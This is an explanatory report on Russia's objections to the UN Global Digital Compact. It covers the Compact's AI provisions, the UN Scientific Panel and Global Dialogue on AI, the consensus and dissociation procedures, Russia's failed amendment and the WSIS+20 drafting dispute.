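# Russia's position on the UN Global Digital Compact and its AI provisions

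## What the Compact says about AI and how the UN adopts such texts

The Global Digital Compact is a non-binding United Nations agreement on digital technology and artificial intelligence. The UN General Assembly, in which each of the 193 member states has one vote, adopted it on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broader text on international cooperation. Russia refused to join the consensus on either text. Yet in November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and financial matters, approved a Russian draft resolution supporting the two AI bodies the Compact had proposed, according to the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026).

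Part of the explanation is procedural. Only one of the Compact's five objectives concerns AI, and states worked out the rules for the two bodies a year later, in a resolution that Russia could judge independently of the Compact. A state also does not have to support every part of a text for it to be adopted "by consensus."

### Where the Compact came from

The idea for the Compact came from the office of UN Secretary-General António Guterres. In 2018 he set up a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation under Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, founder of the Chinese internet company Alibaba. Elena Zinovieva, a professor at MGIMO University in Moscow and a critic of the Compact, notes that one of the 20 members was Russian, though all of them served in a personal capacity. The panel's report recommended that states mark the UN's 75th anniversary in 2020 with a "Global Commitment on Digital Cooperation",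 but the anniversary declaration contained only a general pledge to cooperate better. Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* recounts that Guterres then proposed the Compact itself in his 2021 report *Our Common Agenda* and wanted it ready for a Summit of the Future.

The President of the UN General Assembly usually appoints two ambassadors as co-facilitators to run the meetings in such a negotiation and revise the draft. Rwanda and Sweden filled this role from October 2022, and Zambia replaced Rwanda a year later. The timeline in the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* lists eight themed discussions in the first half of 2023, one of them on AI. In February and March 2024, the co-facilitators consulted governments on one day and everyone else on the next. Negotiations on the text began that April, and only states took part.

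The distinction between consulting and deciding matters for understanding what Russia later said about the Compact. A process is *intergovernmental* if only states decide, even if they consult others. It is *multi-stakeholder* if it is open to companies, civil society and technical experts as well as governments. The drafting of the Compact was intergovernmental, but much of the digital cooperation it promotes is multi-stakeholder.

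The five objectives are:

- to close digital divides and speed up progress on the UN's development goals
- to widen access to the digital economy
- to foster a safe and open digital space that respects human rights
- to improve the governance of data
- to strengthen the international governance of AI

The Compact does not legally bind states, because it is part of an Assembly resolution, which states do not ratify and no court enforces. Zinovieva gives this as one reason many developing countries accepted a text they had doubts about. Another, she says, is that the Compact was an annex to the Pact, so rejecting it meant rejecting the whole Pact.

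The Assembly cannot oblige a government to regulate AI in a particular way, but even with a non-binding text it can create bodies within the UN, give them a secretariat and convene meetings. Those bodies exist whether or not a given state approves of them.

### The AI provisions

The AI provisions are in paragraphs 50 to 63 of annex I to resolution 79/1, in which the Assembly adopted the Pact. In paragraph 50, states recognise the need for a balanced and risk-based approach to governing AI, with all countries represented and all stakeholders taking part. The firm commitments are brief and institutional. The provisions set no limits on AI models and no duties for the companies that build them.

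In paragraph 56(a), states commit to establish an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) within the UN to assess the evidence on AI's risks, opportunities and impact. In paragraph 56(b), they commit to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue), which governments and other stakeholders would hold alongside existing UN meetings. The Compact left almost every practical question about the two bodies open. Under paragraph 57, states were to draw up the bodies' terms of reference through a further intergovernmental process, in consultation with stakeholders, for the Assembly to adopt.

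The objective ends with capacity building, the UN's term for helping poorer countries acquire skills and equipment (paragraphs 61 to 63). States promise partnerships on training and wider access to computing power, data and open AI models. They also ask the Secretary-General for voluntary ways to finance this work.

Paragraph 74 provides for a high-level review of the Compact at the Assembly's 82nd session, which runs from September 2027 to September 2028.

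The preamble of the resolution that set up the Panel and the Dialogue limits both bodies, and the resolution itself, to the non-military domain. Negotiators added this limit in June 2025, two months before adoption, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*.

### How resolution 79/325 built the two bodies

Spain and Costa Rica led the follow-up talks, which produced resolution 79/325 on the Panel and the Dialogue, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025. According to the UN's meeting summary, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the European Union welcomed the Panel's scientific independence and the Dialogue's multi-stakeholder character. But Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77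 and China, a bloc of developing countries, warned others not to mistake the group's flexibility for a retreat from its priorities, above all capacity building.

The Panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General issues an open call with published criteria, and governments may nominate candidates. The Secretary-General then selects the 40 names to recommend, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff may not serve. Candidates must declare financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep their declarations up to date.

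More than 2,600 people were candidates for the first Panel, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States, which regards both bodies as an overreach of the UN's mandate, asked for a recorded vote on the appointments. The Assembly approved the 40 names as a single list on 12 February 2026, by 117 votes to 2 with 2 abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The members' term ends on 11 February 2029.

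The Panel's main task is to produce one report a year summarizing existing research. The resolution describes this report as "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the experts may present the evidence about a risk but may not tell governments how to respond. They can also write briefs on particular themes. Up to twice a year, the Panel's co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, update the Assembly and hear its views. The Panel launched a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Onmanorama (2026), an Indian news site.

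The Panel presents that report at the Dialogue, which meets once a year for at most two days, alternately in Geneva and New York, alongside a larger event. The resolution scheduled the first full Dialogue, which follows a launch meeting in New York in September 2025, for Geneva in 2026, alongside the AI for Good summit of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency. The second is due in New York in 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology for development.

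Each Dialogue combines a multi-stakeholder plenary with a segment for senior government representatives. The agenda ranges from safe AI systems and human rights to open-source software and the compatibility of national rules. At the end, the two co-chairs write a summary. Delegations do not have to agree to it line by line, which makes the Dialogue easy for governments to join but limits what they can settle there.

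Under paragraph 8 of the resolution, the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue must also hold intergovernmental consultations to agree "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance, as an input to the review of the Compact. Under paragraph 12, the Assembly may decide at that review whether the terms of reference of both bodies continue, so it could alter or end the Panel's mandate before the first members finish their term.

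Independent experts write the assessments and relevant stakeholders may speak in the plenary, but states appoint the experts, negotiate the common understandings and decide whether the bodies continue. A government that dislikes multi-stakeholder governance can find much in this design that suits it.

### Consensus, silence and dissociation

DW's *UN reform plan adopted despite Russian opposition* (2024) correctly reported both that member countries had adopted the Pact "by consensus" and that Russia had tried to derail it.

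UN lawyers had found no authoritative definition of consensus, according to a collection of their writings by the secretariat of the UN's trade-law commission (UNCITRAL, 2007). In UN practice, *adoption by consensus* means that a body adopts a text without a vote because no state insists on one. A delegation may object on the record to a paragraph or the entire text without breaking the consensus. A resolution has the same legal force whether it is adopted by consensus or by a vote.

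Any state can prevent a consensus by demanding a vote, which the body must then hold even if the majority objects. Delegations use this power to extract concessions, but it is not a veto, because a small minority will lose the vote. *Action Phase*, a UN guide to Assembly decision-making, adds that the majority may then take back any concessions it made to reach agreement. A government that is nearly alone therefore has some reason to let a text pass and say afterwards that it rejects it.

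Delegations normally try to settle the wording before the formal meeting, often by the *silence procedure*. The chair circulates a draft with a deadline, and if no state objects in time, the draft counts as agreed. An objection "breaks silence" and reopens the disputed passages. The Assembly adopted a formal version in March 2020, when the pandemic prevented it from meeting. According to the United Nations' *Decision-making of the General Assembly by a vote (excluding elections)* (2020), this version gives states at least 72 hours to object, and a state may request a vote during that time or afterwards.

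In 2024 negotiators needed several attempts to close the texts under the silence procedure. States broke silence in July on the third revision of the Compact. CIPESA, an African organisation that works on internet policy, objected in its *Joint Statement* (2024) that this revision was not public. Outside groups could not tell which clauses were in dispute, as the DNS Research Federation complained in *Making sense of the internet*. A draft of the Pact went out on 27 August, and IISD's *Silence Broken on Summit of the Future Outcomes Talks Continue* reported in early September that states had broken silence on it too. On 13 September the Assembly's President, Philemon Yang (2024), circulated another draft with a deadline of 16 September, less than a week before the summit.

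*Dissociation* comes at the end of the process, when a state declares that it does not join the consensus on all or part of a text but lets the text pass. The UN's lawyers treat a delegation that announces it is not taking part in a decision as if it had been absent. The declaration has to be explicit, because a delegation that says nothing counts as part of the consensus. A reservation is milder, because the state joins the consensus and records its disagreement on a point.

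A state that wants to change the text can instead propose an amendment, which the Assembly would ordinarily vote on before voting on the text itself. Opponents can stop that vote with a *no-action motion*. This motion is based on rule 74 of the UN General Assembly's *Rules of Procedure*, which allows any representative to move to adjourn a debate. Two speakers besides the proposer may support the motion and two may oppose it, and the Assembly then votes immediately. The motion passes if more states vote yes than no. If it passes, the Assembly drops the amendment without voting on its content.

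African states made such a motion against Russia's amendment to the Pact. Global Policy Forum (2024), which monitors the UN, quotes their proposal that "no decision be taken" on it. A vote for such a motion is a vote against considering the amendment, but can easily be misread as a vote for the main text.

An invented case shows how these rules combine. Suppose the Assembly is considering a declaration on shared rivers, and one state, Arvania, believes that paragraph 12 would give the UN a say over its dams. Arvania proposes deleting the paragraph. A neighbour moves that the Assembly take no action on the proposal, and the motion carries by 120 votes to 6. The President then asks whether the Assembly wishes to adopt the declaration. Arvania could demand a vote, but after losing so heavily it stays silent. The record states that the Assembly adopted the declaration by consensus, and Arvania's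 ambassador then dissociates her country from the entire text. There is no tally of support for the declaration, because the only vote was on the no-action motion.

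## Russia's objections to the text: who decides, sovereignty and human rights

The day after the Assembly adopted the Compact, Russia told the summit why it had dissociated itself from the consensus. *Statement by Deputy Foreign Minister of the Russian Federation Sergey Vershinin* objects that the Compact helps put non-governmental bodies on an equal footing with governments. It also criticizes the summit documents for omitting the principle of non-interference and strengthening a UN human rights office that Russia considers biased.

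He did not mention AI, but the complaint about non-governmental bodies also applies to the AI provisions, because companies and civil society take part in the Dialogue.

### What Russia asked for in the negotiations

No written submission to the Compact by the Russian government has been found. In December 2023, ICANN (2023), the US-based non-profit that coordinates the internet's names and addresses, reviewed the inputs to the Compact and quoted the EU, the Group of 77 and China, Iran, France and others, but no written submission from Russia. Russia may still have sent one, since ICANN chose excerpts that touched on its own work. The best evidence of Russia's objections is what its officials said in speeches.

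A year before the summit, Lavrov (2023) outlined Russia's position in *Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov's address at the Preparatory Ministerial Meeting*. He supported putting technology on the agenda to reduce digital inequality, democratise internet governance and regulate AI "with strict respect for the sovereignty of all countries". He also wanted the summit to preserve the UN's intergovernmental nature and avoid duplicating other negotiations. By "democratising" he probably meant moving internet governance closer to the UN. Two months before the address, at UN talks on information security, Russia had called for a balanced system of internet governance under UN auspices, according to ICANN.

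Russia was more specific on 29 February 2024, when states commented on an outline of the Compact. According to Digital Watch's *Summary of 29 February 2024 GDC consultations* (2024), which condenses each speech to a few phrases, the Russian delegation wanted:

- standards of accountability for digital corporations, to prevent monopolies
- responsibilities for countering harmful content, particularly for platforms
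- help for developing countries with technology, infrastructure, funding and training
- follow-up through existing institutions
- nothing on international information security

Russia also disagreed that supranational bodies were urgently needed to regulate AI. It had spoken on 12 February too, but the account in Digital Watch's *First round of informal consultations with member states, observers and stakeholders* (2024) is AI-generated and comes with a warning that it may be inaccurate, so what the delegate said can be confirmed only from the recording.

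Russia's request to leave out information security makes sense, given that it was pursuing the subject elsewhere. In May 2023 it had presented a concept for a UN convention on information security, together with Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria, and a separate UN working group was already discussing the subject.

The Compact creates no AI regulator, which is what Russia wanted. The record of the UN General Assembly's *18th plenary meeting* (2024), held two weeks after the summit, shows that the United States took a similar position. Its delegate stressed that nothing in the Compact mandates a new UN office on AI and that Washington would not support one.

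Two Russian organisations sent written submissions in April 2023, but neither spoke for the government. The United Nations published one from a Moscow radio research institute, which asked for clear definitions of internet terms. The other was the *Submission to the Global Digital Compact* (2023) by the International Information Security School, a youth platform at the Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy. The School wanted states to recognise the information space inside each country as part of its sovereign territory and to treat interference with it like physical interference. It also warned that the Compact could shift decisions from states to non-state actors, 17 months before Vershinin made a similar complaint. So the idea was circulating close to the ministry, but the submission is not evidence of what Russian diplomats asked for.

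### Governments and everyone else

Vershinin stated his objection about non-governmental bodies in a sentence or two. With the unstated step filled in, the argument is:

1. The UN is an organisation of states, so states alone should take its decisions.
2. The Compact contains provisions that help non-governmental bodies gain an equal footing with governments in decisions about technology.
3. The Compact therefore undermines the intergovernmental nature of the UN.

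Few governments would dispute the first premise. The second has some basis for the internet, because states recognise in the Compact that internet governance "must continue to be global and multi-stakeholder in nature". Markovski (2024) welcomed this wording on behalf of ICANN in *Key Takeaways from the U.N. Global Digital Compact Process*.

The word "continue" is accurate, because states had already accepted a role for companies and civil society at the World Summit on the Information Society, held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. Russia itself invoked the Tunis agreement in 2023. Under that agreement, each group takes part in its own role, and public policy on the internet remains the sovereign right of states, as Pakistan's delegate pointed out in June 2023. Full involvement in a discussion also gives companies and civil society much less power than an equal vote would.

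The premise is weaker for AI, because states still make the decisions about the Panel and the Dialogue. The proposal that came closest to equal footing was Guterres's Digital Cooperation Forum, in which governments, companies and civil society would together assess progress on digital governance. It was dropped before the first draft of the Compact, as ICANN (2024) noted with approval.

Russia had some grounds for suspicion. According to ICANN, Guterres's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said in October 2022 that Guterres had told the General Assembly the Compact would come about through a multi-stakeholder process or not at all. By June 2023 Guterres was more careful, and distinguished the intergovernmental process, which touches on the sovereignty of member states, from areas where he said it was better to involve everyone.

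Defenders of the Compact can reply that governments negotiated it and that it is not binding. This answers the charge that non-governmental bodies took the decisions well, but it is weaker against a worry about influence, because a company can shape an agenda without having a vote. Vershinin's wording could cover influence too, since he objected to provisions that "facilitate the attempts" at equality, and almost any provision inviting a company to take part could fit that description.

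Russia's conduct elsewhere suggests that it objects to non-governmental organisations taking part even when they cannot vote. In the UN working group on information security, those without UN accreditation had no vote and could attend only if no state objected. According to ICANN's list, Russia objected to 27 organisations, 10 of them American, and Ukraine objected to five Russian ones.

Some Western observers saw the opposite danger. Anda Bologa, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, argued that Russia and China had succeeded in moving digital governance towards state control, because the Compact acknowledges a role for the General Assembly. Bologa and Vershinin contradict each other about the Compact's overall direction, but the final text partly supports both.

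### American influence and Western companies

The Russian academic Zinovieva gives a fuller argument for why it matters who takes part. The argument is her own and goes well beyond what Vershinin said.

Zinovieva starts with ICANN. Its US-registered subsidiary, Public Technical Identifiers, manages the top level of the domain name system, which translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. The subsidiary also allocates blocks of those addresses. Zinovieva concludes that Washington can influence important decisions about the internet, and that the Compact leaves the US in the lead because it endorses multi-stakeholder governance without calling for its "internationalization".

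She is right about the registration, but gives no instance of Washington using this influence. The EU, by contrast, cites ICANN as a success because the US government handed it oversight of these functions in 2016 and its work is open to governments and everyone else. ICANN, which has a stake in the dispute, adds that Russia sits on its Governmental Advisory Committee and that there is no evidence the present system is unbalanced. But that committee only advises, and Russia wants governments to have something close to control.

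Her second argument is about "digital neo-colonialism", by which she means that a few large Western companies resist competition, restrict technology transfer and make developing countries depend on them for data and innovation. She says the Compact does not address this dependence because it treats the digital divide only as a lack of connections and skills.

"Only" is too strong, because the Compact makes promises on computing power and open AI models. But its AI provisions put no duties on companies, and Russia had asked for standards to prevent monopolies. In March 2023, the Russian Mission to the UN had presented *digital sovereignty*, a state's claim to govern networks, data and technology within its jurisdiction, as protection against companies that abuse their dominance.

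Non-governmental organisations from poorer countries need money and organisational help to take part in global institutions, and Zinovieva says they cannot get it without supporting a Western agenda. An equal right to participate would then favour those who can afford to attend. This seems the strongest version of the Russian objection, because it holds even if nobody outside government has a vote. It would also justify a different remedy from the one Russia prefers, such as paying for those organisations to attend.

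She says Russian officials and experts mostly judged the Compact negatively, but she calls its institutional decisions on the internet and AI necessary steps and says Russian experts support them. Mikhail Yakushev of the Higher School of Economics in Moscow was more positive. According to the Coordination Center for TLD .RU/.РФ, which administers Russia's national internet domains, he stressed the Compact's effectiveness and relevance but noted that it had grown to include subjects on which stakeholders disagree.

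### The missing principle of non-interference

Vershinin called it unacceptable to quote universally recognised principles of international law selectively. His argument is roughly as follows:

1. A UN text that restates the principles of international law should not pick some and leave out others of equal standing.
2. The summit documents do not explicitly mention non-interference in the internal affairs of states, or the principle of cooperation.
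3. The documents therefore misrepresent international law, and Russia cannot support them.

On 7 October 2024 Pakistan told the UN General Assembly, on behalf of 16 countries including Russia and China, that they regretted the omission of the principle of non-interference, noting that earlier UN documents had included it. Russia had tried to add the principle in an amendment that failed. Venezuela, one of the 16, complained separately of selectivity towards the UN Charter.

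The omission has little legal effect. Article 2(7) of the UN Charter already bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. States reaffirm the Charter in the Pact, which is a non-binding resolution and could not repeal an article of the Charter. The US delegate said that the Pact and its annexes do not create or change any rights or obligations under international law.

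This reply is incomplete, because Article 2(7) limits only the UN, while Vershinin's principle also covers interference by one government in another's affairs. But nothing in the Compact authorises such interference, so it is hard to see what Russia lost legally.

Russia may be at a diplomatic disadvantage as a result, because delegations like to reuse wording that the UN has already agreed, and a principle missing from a prominent text is slightly harder to insert in the next one. CEPA expected Russia to keep contesting this kind of "UN-agreed language".

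Zinovieva supports the charge of bias with word counts from the Pact, where she found "gender" 35 times, "sovereignty" four times and "intervention" once. However, she is criticising the Compact, and the counts show at most what the Pact's drafters chose to emphasise, not that the text makes states less sovereign.

### Human rights and the office that promotes them

Vershinin's remaining objection was that Russia and many other countries could not support a stronger role for the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, which he described as "known for its bias and for condoning Western interests". His argument holds only if the documents strengthen the office and the office is biased.

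The first premise is true to a modest extent. In the Compact, states acknowledge the office's advisory service on human rights in the digital space. The EU said the Secretary-General was also due to produce a written assessment of the office's financing. Governments can ignore the advice, and the Compact does not oblige anyone to ask for it. Vershinin offered no example to support the second premise, on which his argument mostly depends.

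The EU had pushed for this role from the start. Its *EU Statement* (2024) of 12 February put human rights first among seven priorities and backed an advisory mechanism in the human rights office. It also called for the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting open to companies and civil society, to remain the main global platform for internet governance. After the summit, the EU also asked for human rights and the multi-stakeholder approach to be part of the design of the Panel and the Dialogue.

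The EU and its allies did not get everything they asked for. *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States*, published by the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal organisation, says the human rights wording became vaguer between the first draft and the final version. It adds that Russia and China have often loosened such wording in UN resolutions. Britain would have liked stronger human rights language in all three summit texts. Bologa still considers it a victory for the Western approach that the compact includes human rights law as a core principle.

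Bologa also writes in her article for CEPA that the Kremlin presents its position as a defence of sovereignty but in practice wants to shield itself from international accountability for censorship and digital surveillance.

This claim is about motive and does not settle whether the objections are sound. Non-interference is missing from the Pact, whatever Russia might want it for. But the claim helps explain why Western governments would be wary of the principle in a text about digital technology. A government that regards online content as a purely internal matter can describe outside criticism of its censorship as interference. Russia's request about "harmful content" can also be read in two ways, since the term can cover political dissent as well as fraud or child abuse.

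### Where developing countries parted from Russia

The Group of 77 and China shared much of Russia's position. On 12 February 2024, the group insisted that member states should drive the process throughout (Group of 77, 2024). It asked for the Compact to reaffirm states' sovereign right to set national rules for using the internet and to govern the digital sphere within their jurisdiction. This is close to Russia's understanding of digital sovereignty, although the group added that states must comply with international law.

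The Group of 77 was more open to non-state participants. It praised the involvement of all stakeholders in the preparations and supported a multi-stakeholder approach to internet governance, with each participant keeping to its own role. On 29 February the Group of 77 (2024) also asked for digital cooperation to protect and promote human rights, including the right to development, and did not treat human rights as a Western imposition.

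On AI, the group wanted a leading role for the UN and equal participation by all countries, while Russia played down the need for new regulators. The positions are compatible, because a UN discussion forum is not a supranational regulator, but they differ greatly in emphasis.

The joint statement of the 16 countries contains Russia's complaint about non-interference, along with objections to how the co-facilitators had run the talks, but it omits the complaints about the human rights office and non-governmental bodies. Individual members went further. Venezuela disliked what it called a human rights approach in the documents, and Cuba warned against using the Pact to erode the UN's intergovernmental nature.

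China is the most useful comparison because it started from a position so similar to Russia's. Its written input, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China's Positions on Global Digital Governance* (2023), accused an unnamed country of using technology as a weapon to divide the global internet, and demanded that states take part on equal terms in managing the internet's basic resources. Yet China welcomed the Compact the day after adoption, and two weeks later its ambassador told the UN General Assembly that the text sent a clear political signal on governing AI, with the UN in the lead.

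Developing countries had a practical reason to accept wording they disliked. Closing the digital divide mattered so much to them that most decided to support the Compact, according to Zinovieva, who cites a statement by the Global South Alliance. Despite its warnings, Cuba called the provisions on AI "completely new and essential". It asked the Assembly to move ahead with setting up the Panel and asked the Secretary-General to propose a global fund for AI.

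## The failed amendment and what dissociation changed

When leaders met in New York on Sunday, 22 September 2024, most developing countries had decided to settle for the Pact and the Compact, but Russia had not. Before the adoption, Vershinin asked the Assembly's President, Philemon Yang, to wait until states had agreed on the text. TASS, the Russian state news agency, quoted him in *UNGA member countries adopt Pact for the Future, despite Russia’s objection* as saying, "Technically, we have nothing to adopt today." He blamed Yang's predecessors for this and said Yang had simply run out of time.

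If Yang went ahead anyway, Vershinin said, Russia and several other states would propose an amendment. Yang went ahead. UN press coverage, reposted on the blog nolga1125, gives the order of events:

1. Vershinin introduced the amendment, which he presented as protection for developing countries against Western pressure.
2. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, moved that the Assembly take no action on it.
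3. Mexico and Cameroon supported the motion. Venezuela, speaking also for Iran and Syria, opposed it, and so did Belarus.
4. The Assembly carried the motion by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia, Sudan and Syria voted against.
5. The Assembly adopted the Pact, with the Compact annexed to it, without a vote.

Russia did not demand a vote on the Pact itself, so no tally exists of how many states supported it.

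Accounts of the day often get the vote wrong. The 143 votes were for the no-action motion, not for the Pact. *Summit of the Future Highlights* (Mwangi, Bullon-Cassis and Davenport, 2024) describes them as votes against the amendment, which is close, but the Assembly never voted on the amendment itself. TASS describes the vote correctly, but its subheading, under a headline about the Pact's adoption, reads as if seven countries had voted against the Pact. Accounts also often credit the motion to the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but it came from the Republic of the Congo, which the UN calls "Congo".

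### What the amendment would have added

The proposed amendment, document A/79/L.3 of 20 September, has the same title as the text it would have changed, the UN General Assembly's *The Pact for the Future* (2024). It would have added one paragraph after paragraph 17 of the Pact, and it mentions neither AI nor the Compact.

The first half of the amendment would have had states reaffirm that intergovernmental decision-making drives the UN, and that the UN must not intervene in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. This mostly restates Article 2(7) of the Charter. The second half would have had more practical effect, because it asked the Secretary-General to evaluate whether the UN and its funds and programmes comply with the duty not to intervene. It also asked him to look for duplicated work, "in particular as a result of the adoption of this Pact", and to propose ways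 to avoid it at the Assembly's next session, which began in September 2025.

The amendment would not have changed the wording of the AI provisions. But Sam (2024), a participant in an ICANN mailing list, argued on the day that a paragraph in the Pact's opening part would be an "umbrella concept" for everything after it, including the Compact. That seems right, although the AI provisions already left decisions to states.

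The search for duplication could have mattered more. The Panel and the Dialogue were obvious candidates for such a review because they were new bodies arising from the Pact in a field where several UN agencies already worked. The Secretary-General's proposals would have been due in the session that opened within weeks of the resolution creating the two bodies. A government that wanted them smaller, or folded into an existing agency, could have cited his report. Other governments shared Russia's worry about overlap. According to the record of the UN General Assembly, on 7 October 2024 the United States cautioned against duplicating work on AI, and Switzerland wanted the Panel and the Dialogue to build on existing UN forums.

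Reports also differ on who sponsored the amendment. The document lists six states: Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia and Syria. TASS quotes Vershinin naming only Belarus, Nicaragua and Russia, while Mwangi and colleagues list the six plus Venezuela. There were most likely seven sponsors, since a footnote in the document allows for later changes to the list, and Venezuela's delegate told the Assembly two weeks afterwards that his country had helped submit the amendment. The seven states that voted against the motion were a slightly different group. They included Sudan, which was not a sponsor, but not Venezuela, which spoke against the motion but does not appear among the votes.

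### What the vote measured

The vote shows that hardly any government was willing to reopen the Pact on the morning of the summit, but it is much weaker evidence of what governments thought about non-interference.

Mexico's delegate explained that nobody had raised the amendment during the negotiations, so delegations had not been able to consider it properly. He added that Mexico had hoped to propose amendments of its own, but regarded the existing text as a foundation for future work. Many other delegations had also given things up, and if the Assembly had accepted one late change, they would all have had a reason to ask for theirs.

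On 7 October, Pakistan read out a joint statement in which 16 countries, including Russia, regretted the omission of non-interference. Only four of them (Iran, Nicaragua, Russia and Syria) had voted against the motion. The other 12, including China, Cuba, Egypt and Pakistan, had voted for it, abstained or not voted. So at least 12 governments shared one of Russia's main complaints but did not vote with it.

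Russia's delegate, Chumakov, also said that day that many delegations shared Russia's concerns but perhaps did not dare to say so. This is partly true of non-interference but not of the Pact as a whole, because delegations' complaints conflicted. Australia thought the Compact had missed an opportunity to recognise the vital place of multi-stakeholder cooperation, which was nearly the reverse of Russia's objection. South Africa wanted more on nuclear disarmament, while Russia wanted less.

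The African states' motion to drop the amendment was awkward for Russia. Vershinin had presented the amendment as a defence of the Global South, and the African states were the Global South's largest regional group.

### Had states really negotiated the text?

Russia's complaint about the process is separate from its objections to the content, and some of it is better founded.

Chumakov said that neither the coordinator of the talks nor Western delegations had shown any interest in compromise. He said delegations could state their positions to the coordinators and the room but had no chance to discuss the draft with one another. He also said the role of non-governmental organisations in the revisions was unclear. Vershinin had gone further at the summit, saying that intergovernmental talks on the Pact had not taken place at all.

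Pakistan's statement supports the description of the method. The co-facilitators wrote successive drafts, and states did not negotiate them line by line, although the 16 countries had asked for that throughout. The group did not want the method to become a precedent. Its criticism carries some weight because the group thanked the co-facilitators and included governments, such as Egypt's, that welcomed the result.

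Still, the text appears to have been negotiated rather than dictated by Western governments. South Africa described many months of "intensive and transparent" talks in which everyone could express their views. The preparations took some 18 months and several revisions, and states repeatedly broke silence on the drafts. Each time, the objectors got another round of talks, and some got changes to the text. Pakistan thanked Yang for addressing developing countries' concerns in the last stage about "common but differentiated responsibilities", the principle that richer states should carry more of the burden. Switzerland complained that the text had lost an action on intellectual property and a section on climate and security, even though the vast majority of states had accepted that section.

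Russia's legal objection is harder to dismiss. In resolution 76/307, which set the rules for the summit, the Assembly had said that states would agree on the Pact and its annexes in advance, by consensus. Venezuela called the adoption a flagrant violation of that rule. If "consensus" means that no state still objects when the text comes up for adoption, Venezuela and Russia are right that there was none.

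Read that way, though, the rule would have let any one of 193 governments stop the summit from adopting anything. The Assembly can also depart from its own earlier resolutions, and it arguably did so when it carried the motion and adopted the Pact. Russia could have put the lack of consensus on record simply by asking for a vote, and it chose not to. The next day Vershinin presented this as restraint, saying that Russia "did not block the adoption", but it also meant that Russia has had to argue ever since against a record showing that the Pact was adopted without a vote.

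### What Russia says dissociation does

Vershinin said Russia's dissociation meant that the summit's documents impose no obligations under provisions that lack consensus, and that nobody may copy those provisions into other UN documents without fresh agreement among all member states. Chumakov added in October that the UN Secretariat should not treat them as "guidelines for actions". He defined them as provisions that had drawn formal objections which the final text did not reflect.

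The claim about obligations is correct but makes little legal difference, since neither the Pact nor the Compact is binding. Russia benefits politically, because other governments cannot say that Moscow promised to fulfill the Compact's commitments.

The claim about copying has little legal basis, because a majority in the General Assembly can repeat any wording it likes. It carries more weight in negotiations, where a government that dissociated from the Compact can answer any appeal to agreed wording by saying that it never agreed.

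The instruction to the Secretariat is the weakest of the three. UN officials carry out the requests in resolutions the Assembly adopts, and one member's dissociation does not suspend those requests. If it did, any government could stop the UN's work on a subject by objecting to it, and no state has such a veto in the Assembly.

Russia dissociated itself from the whole Compact, but Chumakov named only five provisions that it rejected. Vershinin had already raised three of them in his speech: the UN's intergovernmental nature, the human rights office and the standing of non-governmental organisations. The other two were faster nuclear disarmament and a rewriting of what states agreed in 2015 about human rights and development.

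Earlier in the same speech, Chumakov had offered to work with other states on goals including wider access to technology and closing the digital divide. He did not mention AI in either his objections or his offer, which left Russia free to support or oppose the AI provisions. His complaint about non-governmental organisations could cover the Dialogue, while his offer on access to technology could cover training and computing power for poorer countries.

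Argentina dissociated itself from the Pact and every annex, including the Declaration on Future Generations, which Russia praised. It invoked private property, freedom of expression and freedom of trade, reasons close to the opposite of Russia's. Iran rejected ten paragraphs of the Compact. None of them were among the AI provisions, but Iran insisted that any mechanism for governing AI respect national sovereignty.

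### A test case: the WSIS+20 review

Russia soon had to defend its rule against automatic copying. In 2025 the Assembly held WSIS+20, the 20-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS). The early drafts of its outcome document referred to the Compact repeatedly.

Russia objected before there was a full draft. In a questionnaire that the United Nations published, its mission commented on an outline and asked the drafters not to refer to "implementation" of the Compact. It suggested harmonising the two processes instead, to avoid duplicated effort.

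Russia's comments on the United Nations' *Zero Draft* (2025), the first full version, were blunter. In the preamble, Russia replaced "Reaffirming" the Pact and the Compact with "Taking note" of them, which in UN usage expresses neither approval nor disapproval. In margin comments, it said that it "has not joined" the Compact and rejected a plan to build the Compact's commitments into existing WSIS mechanisms, partly because not all member states had supported the Compact. It also said that member countries neither developed nor negotiated the Pact, which is hard to reconcile with Vershinin's statement at the summit that Russia had been actively involved in drafting it from the beginning.

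The draft acknowledged the human rights office's advisory service on the digital space, in wording from paragraph 24 of the Compact. In its comments, Russia also said that it had dissociated itself from the Compact because of this paragraph in particular.

Russia's edits on AI were milder. It proposed a new paragraph, 98bis, that would give the UN a central role in discussing AI and promoting respect for state sovereignty in its use, and would require developers of AI systems to comply with national laws. Russia may also have wanted to delete the sentence in the preceding paragraph that reaffirmed the Compact's approach to governing AI, but it wrote no comment there. It said explicitly, however, that it did not support the Compact's approach to data.

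Russia questioned two new AI projects, a UN research programme and a fellowship to train government officials. It asked "What for?" about the first, since states had already established the Panel, and suggested leaving the second to the Panel too. A year after dissociating itself from the Compact, Russia was citing the Panel, which the Compact had called for, as a reason not to create anything more.

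The preamble went through these versions:

| Version | Wording on the Pact and the Compact |
|---|---|
| Zero draft | "Reaffirming" both |
| Russia's edit | "Taking note" of both |
| Draft of 7 November 2025 | "Reaffirming" both |
| Draft of 3 December 2025 | "Reaffirming" both |
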